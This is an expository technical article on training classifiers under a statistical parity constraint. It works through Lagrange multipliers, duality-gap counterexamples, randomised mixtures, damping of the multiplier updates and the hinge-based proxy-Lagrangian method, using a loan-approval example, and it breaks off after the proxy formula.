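# Training classifiers under a statistical parity constraint: the proxy-Lagrangian method and its optimisation difficulties

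## Statistical parity as a constraint on training

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. It requires a classifier to give favourable answers at the same rate to every protected group, for example to men and women, or to people of different races. A developer can pursue it by changing the training data, by adjusting a finished model's decision thresholds for each group, or by imposing it as a constraint during training. Training under this constraint is difficult, especially for neural networks. In 2018 Andrew Cotter and colleagues at Google proposed the proxy-Lagrangian method for doing so.

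### Scores, losses and rates

A binary classifier sorts cases into a positive and a negative class, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Most compute a numerical score $f(x;\theta)$ for each case $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and then compare the score with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, a score of 0.3 puts a case in the positive class and a score of −0.1 puts it in the negative class.

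Training sets the classifier's parameters. The developer gathers past cases whose true outcomes, or labels, are known, and chooses a loss function, which is large when the score favours the wrong label and small when it favours the right one. The training loss is the average loss over all the cases. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes how the training loss changes with each parameter, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Using every case at every step is too slow on a large data set, so the algorithm makes a noisy estimate of that direction from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the cases.

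Statistical parity concerns the positive-prediction rate, the share of a set of cases $D$ that the classifier labels positive:

$$p(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x;\theta) \ge 0]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the rate is an average of yes-or-no answers. Scores of 0.01 and 5 count the same. The rate is easy to understand but awkward to train on, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no decision. The rate then stays the same, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot use it to update the parameters.

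### Parity as a rate constraint

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, treat parity as one member of a large family. They define a rate constraint as a limit on a weighted sum of positive- and negative-prediction rates over chosen sets of examples. Minimum accuracy for one region fits the definition, and so does a cap on how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one. For parity the sets are the whole population $D$ and each group $D_k$ within it:

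$$p(D) - p(D_k) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every group } k$$

The slack $\kappa$ is the parity gap that the constraint tolerates. A slack of 0.02 lets a group's rate fall up to two percentage points below the overall rate. The violation is the amount by which the left side exceeds the limit, here $p(D) - p(D_k) - \kappa$, and it is negative when the gap is smaller than the slack. A model that satisfies every constraint is feasible.

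Strict parity means $\kappa = 0$ in both directions, but strict equality is a poor training constraint. It may be impossible to satisfy, since a group of seven people cannot have a rate of exactly one half. Cotter and colleagues also advise allowing some slack because a larger set of acceptable models makes training by noisy gradient steps more stable.

As written, the constraint sets a lower bound on each group's positive prediction rate but no direct upper bound. With two groups of similar size this hardly matters, because one group's rate cannot be far above the average unless the other's is well below it. But a very small group barely affects the average, so its rate could be far above it while every other group stays within the slack. A developer who wants to prevent this can add the same inequality with the sign reversed.

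### One thousand loan applicants

Suppose a bank's classifier scores 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It approves 300 people in group A, a rate of 50%, and 150 in group B, a rate of 37.5%. The overall approval rate is 45%. Group B's rate is 7.5 percentage points below the overall rate and 12.5 below group A's.

Whether this classifier satisfies "parity with some slack" depends on how the developer writes the condition. The developer can compare group B with everyone or with group A, and set the slack as a number of percentage points (additive slack) or as a proportion (multiplicative slack). The 80% rule uses multiplicative slack.

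| Constraint on group B | Value in the example | Violation | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.02 below the overall rate | 0.075 below | 0.055 | No |
| At most 0.10 below the overall rate | 0.075 below | −0.025 | Yes |
| At most 0.10 below group A | 0.125 below | 0.025 | No |
| At least 80% of the overall rate | 0.375, floor 0.36 | −0.015 | Yes |
| At least 80% of group A's rate | 0.375, floor 0.40 | 0.025 | No |

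The same 450 approvals pass the 80% rule if group B's approval rate is compared with the overall rate, but fail if it is compared with group A's. The overall rate is the looser standard because it includes group B, whose low rate pulls the average down. With two groups, each group's gap to the overall rate equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population. For group B this is 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5 points. A slack of 0.02 against the overall rate therefore allows a gap of 3.3 points between A and B. If the bank keeps its total at 450 loans, it must move 22 approvals from group A to group B to meet that slack, or 26 to meet a slack of 0.02 between the two groups.

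Constraints that compare groups with each other have drawbacks in training, though they seem the more faithful reading of parity. With ten groups, comparing each group with the overall rate takes ten constraints, while comparing every pair in both directions takes ninety. Each pairwise constraint also relies on two small sets of people, whereas a constraint against the overall rate relies on one small set and one large one. Cotter and colleagues report that constraints on larger data sets generally work better, since small ones raise the risk of overfitting and of degenerate solutions, meaning models that technically satisfy the constraint in a useless way. They offer this as practical experience, without an experiment that isolates the effect.

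### The trouble with proportions

They also object to multiplicative slack because it allows degenerate solutions. In their example, a constraint caps each group's false positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that a model labels positive) at 125% of the overall rate. Training can satisfy this constraint by making the model less accurate for everybody, since raising the overall rate loosens the limit.

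Parity has the same weakness. In the loan example, the classifier fails the 80% test because group B's approval rate of 37.5% is only 75% of group A's 50%. If the bank approves another 12.5% of each group, 75 more people in A and 50 more in B, the rates become 62.5% and 50%. The ratio is now exactly 80%, so the constraint holds, although the gap between the groups is still 12.5 points. The constraint doesn't depend on whether the 125 additional borrowers can repay their loans.

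Additive slack does not reward this kind of inflation, and Cotter and colleagues find it more likely to produce reasonable models for many constraints. However, it can be too loose when positive decisions are rare. If an employer interviews 2% of all applicants, a slack of 0.02 permits a group to get no interviews, whereas the 80% rule would require a rate of at least 1.6%. Developers have to use a smaller additive slack when rates are this low.

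The proportional version usually means $p(D_k) \ge 0.8\,p(D)$, as in the table, or the same inequality with another group's rate on the right, but some published formulas differ. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* gives $p(D) - \kappa\, p(D_k) \ge 0$, which puts a ceiling on a group's rate instead of a floor, so a bank that refused everyone in group B would pass. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, use "80% rule" to mean that the minority receives at least 80% of all positive predictions. In the example, this would reserve at least 360 of the 450 loans for group B and leave at most 90 for the 600 people in group A.

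The usual rule comes from American employment law, although *Two-Player Games* traces it to a 1995 statute on housing for older people. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's 75% would fail that standard. Such evidence supports a claim of disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critical account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee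 Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote was 2 to 1 and left disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in place, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue on the theory, as the law firm Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* explains.

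### A criterion that ignores the labels

The parity constraint depends only on the classifier's decisions and each person's group, not on the true outcome, such as whether a loan applicant would have repaid.

Statistical parity can be measured without labels, which is partly a convenience for the developer. Labels are expensive, and in lending they are also unrepresentative, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The applications it refused have no labels, but they can all count towards the model's approval rates for each group. Cotter and colleagues point out that a developer can train for accuracy on whatever labelled cases are available and impose the constraint on a much larger unlabelled set drawn from the population the model will face.

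Ignoring the labels can also be justified in principle. If past lending officers judged group B more harshly, or if the records sample the group badly, a fairness criterion based on those records will be flawed too. Cotter and colleagues regard label-based fairness goals as most compelling when the developer trusts the labels, and less so when the data have flaws of this kind, which the literature calls a negative legacy.

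The objection comes from the opposite case, where the labels are sound and the groups differ in their base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive. Suppose that exactly 300 people in group A and 150 in group B would repay. A perfect classifier approves only those 450, and its parity gap is 12.5 points. To reach exact parity with the same number of loans, the bank has to refuse 30 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 30 in group B who would not. The minimum loss of accuracy depends on how far apart the base rates are, but a perfect classifier cannot satisfy exact parity whenever they differ. Because parity ignores the labels, it also allows unequal treatment when base rates are equal. A bank could satisfy it exactly while choosing carefully within group A and at random within group B.

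Equal opportunity, an alternative criterion from Hardt and colleagues (2016), applies the same comparison only to people whose true label is positive. In lending, people who would repay should have an equal chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The perfect classifier in the example satisfies this criterion, so imposing it would not reduce accuracy. But the criterion needs labels, and any unfairness in them carries over to it.

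Choosing between statistical parity and equal opportunity for a given bank is a moral and legal question that no training method can settle. The proxy-Lagrangian method works for both, since equal opportunity is also a rate constraint, with the set $D_k$ restricted to its positively labelled members.

### From constraint to Lagrangian

Gradient descent, as described so far, lowers one number and knows nothing of side conditions. The classical way to add them is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraints into the quantity that training minimises. Write $g_0(\theta)$ for the training loss and $g_i(\theta)$ for the violation of constraint $i$. With $m$ constraints,

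$$L = g_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 g_1(\theta) + \lambda_2 g_2(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m g_m(\theta)$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a multiplier, a non-negative weight on the violation of one constraint. When all the multipliers are zero, the Lagrangian equals the training loss. As a multiplier grows, the parameters that minimise the Lagrangian move towards satisfying the corresponding constraint.

After each model update, the procedure adds each constraint's violation, times a step size, to the corresponding multiplier, and resets the multiplier to zero if it falls below zero. A constraint that the model keeps violating therefore gains weight at every round, while one satisfied with slack loses weight until it drops out of the sum. Cotter and colleagues describe this as a game in which a model player picks $\theta$ to minimise the Lagrangian and a multiplier player picks $\lambda$ to maximise it.

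In a toy version of the loan example, group B's rate may be at most 0.02 below the overall rate, and the gap starts at 0.075. Assume that narrowing the gap by $t$ adds $10t^2$ to the training loss, so each further reduction of the same size adds more loss than the last. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is smallest at $t = \lambda/20$. The multiplier starts at zero and the violation is 0.055, so with a step size of 2 the first update raises the multiplier to 0.11. The model then narrows the gap a little, which shrinks the violation and makes the next update smaller. The process converges to $\lambda = 1.1$, where the gap is exactly 0.02. This value is also the rate at which the loss would fall if the bank allowed a slightly larger gap.

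A fixed penalty has almost the same form. The developer adds a weight times the violation to the loss whenever the violation is positive, and keeps the weight constant. If the developer guesses 0.5 in the toy example, training stops with a gap of 0.05, well outside the slack. The right weight is 1.1, but finding it takes repeated training runs, and it is right only for this problem. If new data double the loss added by narrowing the gap, a penalty of 1.1 leaves the gap at 0.0475, while a multiplier automatically rises to 2.2 and brings the gap back to 0.02.

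Cotter and colleagues argue for constraints over penalties mainly because a constraint has an absolute meaning. "At most two points below the overall rate" means the same whether the developer imposes one condition or a hundred, whereas penalty weights interact, and adding one can spoil the setting of another. An auditor can also check whether a constraint is met. They add that finding out whether a violation is above zero, and hence whether the penalty applies, requires scoring the whole data set, which defeats the purpose of training on mini-batches.

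Training with multipliers still requires choosing a step size, and the theory behind the method also requires an upper limit on how large the multipliers may grow. In the toy problem, the multiplier settled because the loss is convex. On the non-convex loss of a neural network, the two players may cycle indefinitely without converging.

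## Why Lagrange multipliers can fail for neural networks

The two players can cycle because, without convexity, their game may have no equilibrium. Small examples that can be checked by hand prove this, and theorems establish what training with multipliers achieves under stated assumptions. Neither the examples nor the theorems show how often real networks trained for parity have difficulties.

### Why convex problems settle

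Lagrange multipliers work when the training loss and all the constraint functions are convex in the parameters. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

The game between the two players is zero-sum. The model player pays the value of the Lagrangian to the multiplier player, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the model player has to choose first. If its model violates a constraint, the multiplier player can put an enormous weight on the violation and collect an enormous payment. The model player therefore does best with the feasible model that has the lowest training loss, which is the solution of the constrained problem. Now suppose the multiplier player chooses first, and the model player replies with whatever model minimises the weighted sum. Replying is an advantage, so the payment is the same or lower. The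 difference between the two payments is the duality gap:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\theta,\lambda) \;-\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\lambda)$$

In the toy loan problem the duality gap is zero. Narrowing the disparity by the required 0.055 adds 10 × 0.055² = 0.03025 to the loss. If the multiplier player instead chooses a weight $\lambda$ first, the model player narrows the disparity by $\lambda/20$, and the Lagrangian exceeds the unconstrained loss by $0.055\lambda - \lambda^2/40$. This excess is largest at $\lambda = 1.1$, where it also equals 0.03025.

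A pure equilibrium is one model and one set of multipliers such that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The model in any such pair solves the constrained problem. It satisfies every constraint, because otherwise the multiplier player would gain by raising the multiplier on a violated constraint. Any constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero, because otherwise the multiplier player would gain by lowering it. The Lagrangian at the equilibrium therefore equals the training loss. For any other feasible model, the constraint terms are zero or negative under the same multipliers, so its loss is at least as large as its Lagrangian, which is at least as large as the equilibrium value. No feasible model therefore has a lower training loss than the equilibrium model.

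This argument does not use convexity. Convexity guarantees that an equilibrium exists, by the minimax theorem (von Neumann, 1928). It also helps when the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it, because a developer can then average the parameters of all the iterates. In a convex problem, the averaged model's loss and violations are no larger than the averages of the iterates' own. Averaging the parameters of neural networks carries no such guarantee.

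### A failure in one dimension

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a single parameter:

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le 0.5$$

Here $x$ stands for the model, $\cos x$ for the training loss and $\sin x$ for the quantity that the constraint limits. As $x$ increases, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and $\sin x$ rises from 0 to 1. The best feasible point is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ reaches its limit of 0.5 and the loss is 0.866.

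The Lagrangian is $\cos x + \lambda(\sin x - 0.5)$. For every non-negative $\lambda$ this function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. It equals $1 - 0.5\lambda$ at $x = 0$ and $0.5\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $\lambda < 1$, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which exceeds the constraint's limit by 0.5. If $\lambda > 1$, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but has the highest possible loss. If $\lambda = 1$, the two endpoints tie. No fixed $\lambda$ puts the minimum at the constrained optimum, $\pi/6$. Setting the derivative to zero at $\pi/6$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.577$, but for this $\lambda$ the Lagrangian has its maximum there.

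Adjusting the weight during training does no better than fixing it. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero with a step size of 0.3, and the model player minimises the Lagrangian exactly in each round. For the first seven rounds the model stays at $\pi/2$, and each violation of 0.5 adds 0.15 to the multiplier. When the multiplier reaches 1.05, the model jumps to 0. The constraint is now satisfied with a slack of 0.5, so the multiplier drops to 0.90 and the model jumps back to $\pi/2$. This cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size reduces the multiplier's swings, but the model still jumps across the whole interval.

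Gradient descent moves the model gradually, and it fails in other ways. Ramirez and colleagues report that with plain multiplier updates the model either oscillates around the solution or stops at one end, 0 or $\pi/2$, depending on the limit they set on $\sin x$. At $\pi/2$ the gradient of $\sin x$ is zero, so even a huge multiplier cannot move the model. At 0 the gradient of the loss is zero, so once the multiplier has fallen to zero, nothing moves the model towards a lower loss.

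The method fails because of the duality gap. If the multiplier player moves first, its best weight is 1, which guarantees a payoff of 0.5. If the model player moves first, the payoff is 0.866. The gap is 0.366, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

### Mixing two bad models

Suppose a coin toss now sets $x$ to one of the two ends, 0 or $\pi/2$. The average of $\sin x$ is 0.5, so the constraint holds on average, and the average loss is also 0.5. The best single point that satisfies the constraint has a loss of 0.866.

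On a plot of $\cos x$ against $\sin x$, the single models trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, while mixtures of its two endpoints lie on the straight line beneath it. At $\sin x = 0.5$ the line is 0.366 below the arc, and this advantage of mixing equals the duality gap.

A mixed equilibrium is a pair of probability distributions, one over models and one over multipliers, such that neither player can do better on average by changing its own distribution. The coin toss and a multiplier of 1 form a mixed equilibrium. With this multiplier, both ends minimise the Lagrangian, so the model player cannot do better. The average violation is zero, so the multiplier player gains nothing by changing the multiplier.

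For a bank, the equivalent is a randomised classifier that draws one of several models for each applicant. Its expected approval rates can satisfy parity even if no single model does, but two identical applicants may get different decisions. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that randomising makes decisions harder to explain and requires the developer to store a growing sequence of models.

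In *Two-Player Games*, Cotter and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample. The parameters range over a rectangle, the objective is strictly concave, and three linear constraints leave a triangular feasible region inside the rectangle. Linear terms add no curvature, so the Lagrangian is concave whatever the multipliers, and its minimum always lies at one of the rectangle's four corners. All four corners are infeasible, so a model player that minimises the Lagrangian exactly never produces a feasible model, whereas in the cosine example it produced one every other round.

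A suitable mixture of corners still satisfies all three constraints on average, although every model in it violates at least one. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners.

These examples are far simpler than any neural network, but they prove that non-convexity alone can remove the equilibrium, without noise or difficult data. The plain method sometimes works in practice. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points under the constraint that its average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. Plain multiplier updates reached the target at 15 of 20 step sizes. None of the same 20 values worked as a fixed penalty weight, though they concede that a finer search might have found one that did. Their constraint was on an average of smooth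 probabilities, which is easier to train on than a count of decisions.

### What theory guarantees for mixtures

Multiplier training produces a sequence of models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ and multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$. Theorem 1 of Cotter and colleagues gives a condition under which a random draw from those models nearly solves the constrained problem. It limits the sum of the multipliers to a maximum $R$ and requires the two sequences to form an approximate mixed equilibrium:

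$$\max_{\lambda}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t,\lambda) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta,\lambda_t) \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The left-hand term is the highest average value that the multiplier player could have achieved with one fixed choice of weights, given the models that appeared. The other term is the lowest average value that the model player could have achieved with one fixed model, given the multipliers that appeared. If $\epsilon$ is small, neither player could have done much better with a fixed choice.

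The theorem concerns a classifier that draws one of the $T$ models with equal probability. The classifier's expected training loss exceeds that of the best feasible model by at most $\epsilon$, and its expected violation of any constraint is at most $\epsilon/(R - \bar\lambda)$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the sum of the average multipliers.

The first bound follows by substitution. Setting all multipliers to zero shows that the left-hand term is at least the average loss of the models. Setting $\theta$ to the best feasible model shows that the other term is at most that model's loss, because its constraint violations are zero or negative. The average loss therefore exceeds the best feasible model's loss by at most $\epsilon$. For the bound on violations, the proof puts the entire weight $R$ on the worst-violated constraint and compares the resulting penalty with the penalty for the same models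 under the average multipliers.

The violation bound is useless if $\bar\lambda$ is close to $R$. Cotter and colleagues rule this out when some model satisfies every constraint with a margin $\gamma$, because $\bar\lambda$ is then at most $(\epsilon + B)/\gamma$, where $B$ is the range of the training loss. In the cosine example, $x = 0$ has a margin of 0.5 and the loss has a range of 1. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average multiplier is therefore at most 2.2, and setting $R = 4$ limits the expected violation to 0.056. Their convergence result guarantees $\epsilon = 0.1$ after 800 rounds if the model player minimises exactly. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many rounds.

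The result is an average over all the models, and any one of them, including the last, may be infeasible. The developer also has to store $T$ models, though Cotter and colleagues show how to reduce these to a few.

### The solver that nobody has

To reach an approximate equilibrium, the model player must nearly minimise its objective. Cotter and colleagues assume an oracle that, given any weighted sum of the loss and constraint functions, returns a model whose value is within $\rho$ of the lowest possible. The functions may be non-convex, and they may be discontinuous, as positive-prediction rates are. Under this assumption, it does not matter that the rates have zero gradients almost everywhere.

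No such solver exists for neural networks in general. Gradient descent stops where no small step helps, which may be far from the global minimum. In the cosine example with the multiplier at 0.5, gradient descent from $x = 0.1$ converges to $x = 0$, where the Lagrangian is 0.75. The Lagrangian is 0.25 at the other end, so the solver's error $\rho$ is 0.5. This error contributes directly to $\epsilon$, and extra rounds do not reduce it.

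Cotter and colleagues call the assumption of an oracle unrealistic. In practice, they use stochastic gradient descent instead, which they acknowledge has no guarantees on a non-convex problem. They hope that training produces enough good models to build a mixture from.

Gradient descent seems to find good solutions in deep learning despite the lack of a guarantee, which partly justifies using Lagrange multipliers with neural networks. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, cite both experiments and theory for this, and argue that minimising the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers is no harder than ordinary training. That is reasonable for smooth losses, but not for a Lagrangian that contains rates of yes-or-no decisions, because those rates give gradient descent no signal.

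### The same game with a classifier as the solver

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a more concrete oracle for this game and optimises over randomised classifiers from the start. The expected error and expected positive-prediction rates of a mixture are linear in its probabilities, so the problem is convex whatever the underlying models are, and an equilibrium exists.

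Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It keeps a running total of each constraint's violations, multiplied by a step size, and computes the multipliers from the exponentials of those totals, scaled so that their sum stays below a fixed maximum. Constraints with a history of violation thus gain weight quickly.
2. It converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible decision about each training example.
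3. It trains a classifier to minimise the total cost and adds it to the mixture, in which every classifier has equal probability.
4. It stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance by deviating from the average play.

The fairness constraint enters ordinary training through the costs of the classifier's decisions. In the earlier loan example, group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B 40%, and group B's approval rate is too low. Before any adjustment, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Suppose the only non-zero multiplier is 0.1, on the constraint that group B's rate must not fall below the overall rate. The formula of Agarwal and colleagues then lowers the cost of approving a group B applicant by 0.15 and raises the cost of approving a group A applicant by 0.10. To minimise expected cost, the classifier should approve group B applicants whose chance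 of repaying exceeds 42.5% and group A applicants whose chance exceeds 55%. Without the multiplier, both thresholds would be 50%.

Step 3 needs the oracle because the proof requires the classifier with the lowest total cost. The guarantee can also take many rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. For two groups, a maximum of 10 on the multipliers and a tolerance of 0.1, the worst-case bound is about 257,500 rounds. The disparity then exceeds the slack by at most 0.12, plus a sampling error. Actual runs can stop much sooner because the algorithm checks the tolerance as it goes, but training a large network even a few dozen times takes a lot of computation.

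Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid randomising when there are only two groups. The developer trains one classifier for each weight in a grid and keeps the best. This can fail, as in the cosine example, where no fixed weight reaches the constrained solution. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a deterministic classifier may be less accurate or violate the constraint modestly.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers with more than two classes and to several fairness criteria at once. Its convergence proof also relies on linearity in the mixture and a nearly optimal learner.

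### Rich models have smaller gaps

The counterexamples have one or two parameters, and a large network can represent far more functions. Chamon and colleagues prove that this matters. They bound the difference between the best value $P^*$ of the constrained problem and the value $\hat D^*$ that the multiplier player can secure on the training sample:

$$|P^* - \hat D^*| \le (1 + \Delta)(M\nu + \zeta)$$

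The number $\nu$ measures how closely a single model in the class can approximate any average of models. The constant $M$ limits how fast the losses change with the model's output, $\Delta$ grows with the size of the multipliers, and $\zeta$ is the sampling error. A richer network has a smaller $\nu$ and hence a smaller gap, but it needs more data to keep $\zeta$ small.

A rich model can replace the random choice between two models with a fixed rule that uses applicants' features to assign half of them to the first model and half to the second. The averages stay the same, and the same applicant always gets the same answer. To make this work for non-convex losses, Chamon and colleagues assume that no single feature profile has a positive probability, so that the rule can divide the population as finely as necessary. A data set with only yes-or-no features does not strictly meet this condition,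 because many people share a profile.

Only part of the result applies to parity without an extra assumption. If the model could be any function, the gap would be zero even for yes-or-no rates. The bound for actual networks, however, assumes that the losses are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the output causes only a proportionally small change in the loss. A positive-prediction rate breaks this assumption because a tiny change in scores can flip every decision near the threshold. In their fairness application, Chamon and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and add a margin assumption, which typically limits how many cases score close to the threshold.

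A small duality gap also does not guarantee a feasible model. The multiplier player can reach nearly the optimal value of the constrained problem, but several models may minimise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, and some of them may violate the constraints. Chamon and colleagues say that their guarantee on the value does not make the final model near-optimal or even approximately feasible. To guarantee feasibility, they go back to drawing a model at random from all the iterates.

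Elenter and colleagues partly solve this problem. They prove that at the best multipliers, every model that minimises the Lagrangian nearly matches the constraint values of the ideal solution, so no randomising is necessary. The bound on the error is proportional to the square root of $\nu$, so a model rich enough to cut $\nu$ to a quarter halves it. But the proof requires losses that are smooth and convex in the model's output, so it covers cross-entropy, a common training loss, but not the positive-prediction rates that statistical parity constrains.

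Their theorem also applies only once the multipliers have reached their optimal values. In their fairness experiment, which limited how much predictions could change when a person's recorded race or gender changed, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the training iterations they show. Cotter and colleagues observed similar oscillation on the same COMPAS criminal-justice data.

Researchers still rely on these bounds. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) restate the small-gap theorem and cite evidence that $\nu$ can be made arbitrarily small in deep networks, including transformers. They also warn that even if each constraint holds with high probability, the probability that all of them hold can be low, which matters for parity with many groups. For example, if ten independent constraints each hold with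 95% probability, the probability that all ten hold is about 60%.

### Damping the multiplier

Another way to address the counterexamples is to keep a single model and change the multiplier's update rule. Plain updates depend only on the accumulated violations, so by the time a constraint is satisfied, its multiplier may be far too high and take many rounds to come down.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats this as an engineering control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature. The violation is the error signal and the multiplier is the control. A proportional-integral (PI) controller combines the accumulated error with a response to the current one:

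$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\, g_t + \omega\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $g_t$ is the violation at step $t$, $\eta$ is the ordinary step size and $\omega$ is the damping coefficient. If the violation has just fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, with $\eta = 2$ and $\omega = 10$, a plain update would raise the multiplier by 0.06. The damping term contributes −0.20, so the multiplier falls by 0.14 before the model overshoots.

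On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found that PI updates with strong damping (a coefficient of 12) reached the constrained solution at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. This is surprising at first, because the solution is at the top of a hill in the Lagrangian and gradient descent should move away from it.

The augmented Lagrangian, a method from around 1970, provides the explanation. It adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, so that near the limit the function becomes

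$$\cos x + \lambda(\sin x - 0.5) + \tfrac{c}{2}(\sin x - 0.5)^2$$

The penalty is zero at the solution and grows on either side, which turns the local maximum there into a local minimum. In this example, the curvature at $\pi/6$ becomes positive once $c$ exceeds about 1.54. With $c = 12$ and the multiplier at 0.577, the function equals 0.87 at the solution and 1.79 at $\pi/2$. At $x = 0$ it is 0.99, because the method stops penalising points that satisfy the constraint by a large enough margin.

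Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that the two techniques produce exactly the same sequence of models when the constraints are equalities, the damping coefficient equals $c$ and the starting multipliers correspond. For inequality constraints, such as parity with slack, the sequences differ, but the methods have the same stable resting points. With enough damping, these are exactly the well-behaved local solutions of the constrained problem.

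On the cosine problem, damping finds the best single model, with a loss of 0.866, while mixing reaches an average loss of 0.5 with models that are individually poor. A developer who cannot deploy a randomised classifier may reasonably prefer the single model despite its higher loss.

The 2025 proof guarantees only local convergence for non-convex problems such as neural network training, so the guarantee applies only once training is close to a solution. The amount of damping needed depends on that solution, which is unknown in advance, and too much damping slows convergence. If training takes several model steps between multiplier updates, the equivalence holds only for the first step, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in that case.

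The proof also assumes that the constraint functions are twice differentiable. A parity constraint depends on counts of yes-or-no decisions, so it is not differentiable, and a developer can apply the result only to a smooth substitute for the positive-prediction rate. A model that satisfies the substitute may still violate parity.

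## The proxy-Lagrangian method and what is proved about it

The proxy-Lagrangian method has two players. The model player trains on a smooth substitute for the positive-prediction rate, while the multiplier player uses the actual rate, computed from the classifier's decisions.

### Why a rate gives no gradient

Group B has 400 applicants in the loan example, so its approval rate can change only in steps of 1/400. A plot of the rate against any one model parameter looks like a staircase. The slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps.

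The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla g_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 \nabla g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m \nabla g_m(\theta)$$

For rate constraints, every term after $\nabla g_0$ is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent moves the model as it would without any constraint. The multiplier on a violated constraint keeps growing, but this has no effect on the model because the gradient it multiplies is zero.

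The model player has to differentiate the constraint, but the multiplier player only needs its value. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_i$ is the violation $g_i(\theta)$, which can be computed by counting decisions. Cotter and colleagues built their method on this difference, and they call a surrogate that only one player uses a proxy.

Earlier methods used a surrogate for both players, which keeps the game zero-sum but trains the model to meet the surrogate's limit instead of the real one. As Cotter and colleagues point out, the resulting model may violate the true constraint or satisfy it by a much larger margin than necessary.

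### A hinge in place of the count

To build a proxy for parity, the developer first rewrites the constraint so that every rate in it has a positive coefficient. A group's approval and refusal rates add up to one, so subtracting the approval rate is the same as adding the refusal rate and subtracting one. With $p^+$ for the positive-prediction rate and $p^-$ for the negative-prediction rate, the constraint for group $k$ becomes

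$$p^+(D) + p^-(D_k) \le 1 + \kappa$$

In the loan example, the overall approval rate is 0.45 and group B's refusal rate is 0.625, which add up to 1.075. With a slack of 0.02, the limit is 1.02, so the violation is 0.055, as before.

The positive coefficients matter because the developer now replaces each rate with something larger. If a coefficient were negative, a larger substitute would lower the expression and make the proxy easier to satisfy than the true constraint.

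Each rate is an average of yes-or-no indicators, and a hinge function lies on or above each indicator:

$$\mathbf{1}[f \ge 0] \le \max(0,\, 1 + f), \qquad \mathbf{1}[f < 0] \le \max(0,\, 1 - f)$$

An applicant with a score of 0.3 counts as 1 approval, and the hinge gives 1.3. An applicant with a score of −0.1 counts as 0 approvals, and the hinge gives 0.9. The approval hinge reaches zero only at scores of −1 and below. Putting the hinges into the constraint gives the proxy:

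$$\tilde g_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max(0,\, 1 + f(x;\theta)) + \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{x \in D_k}\max(0,\, 1 - f(x;\theta)) - 1 - \kappa$$

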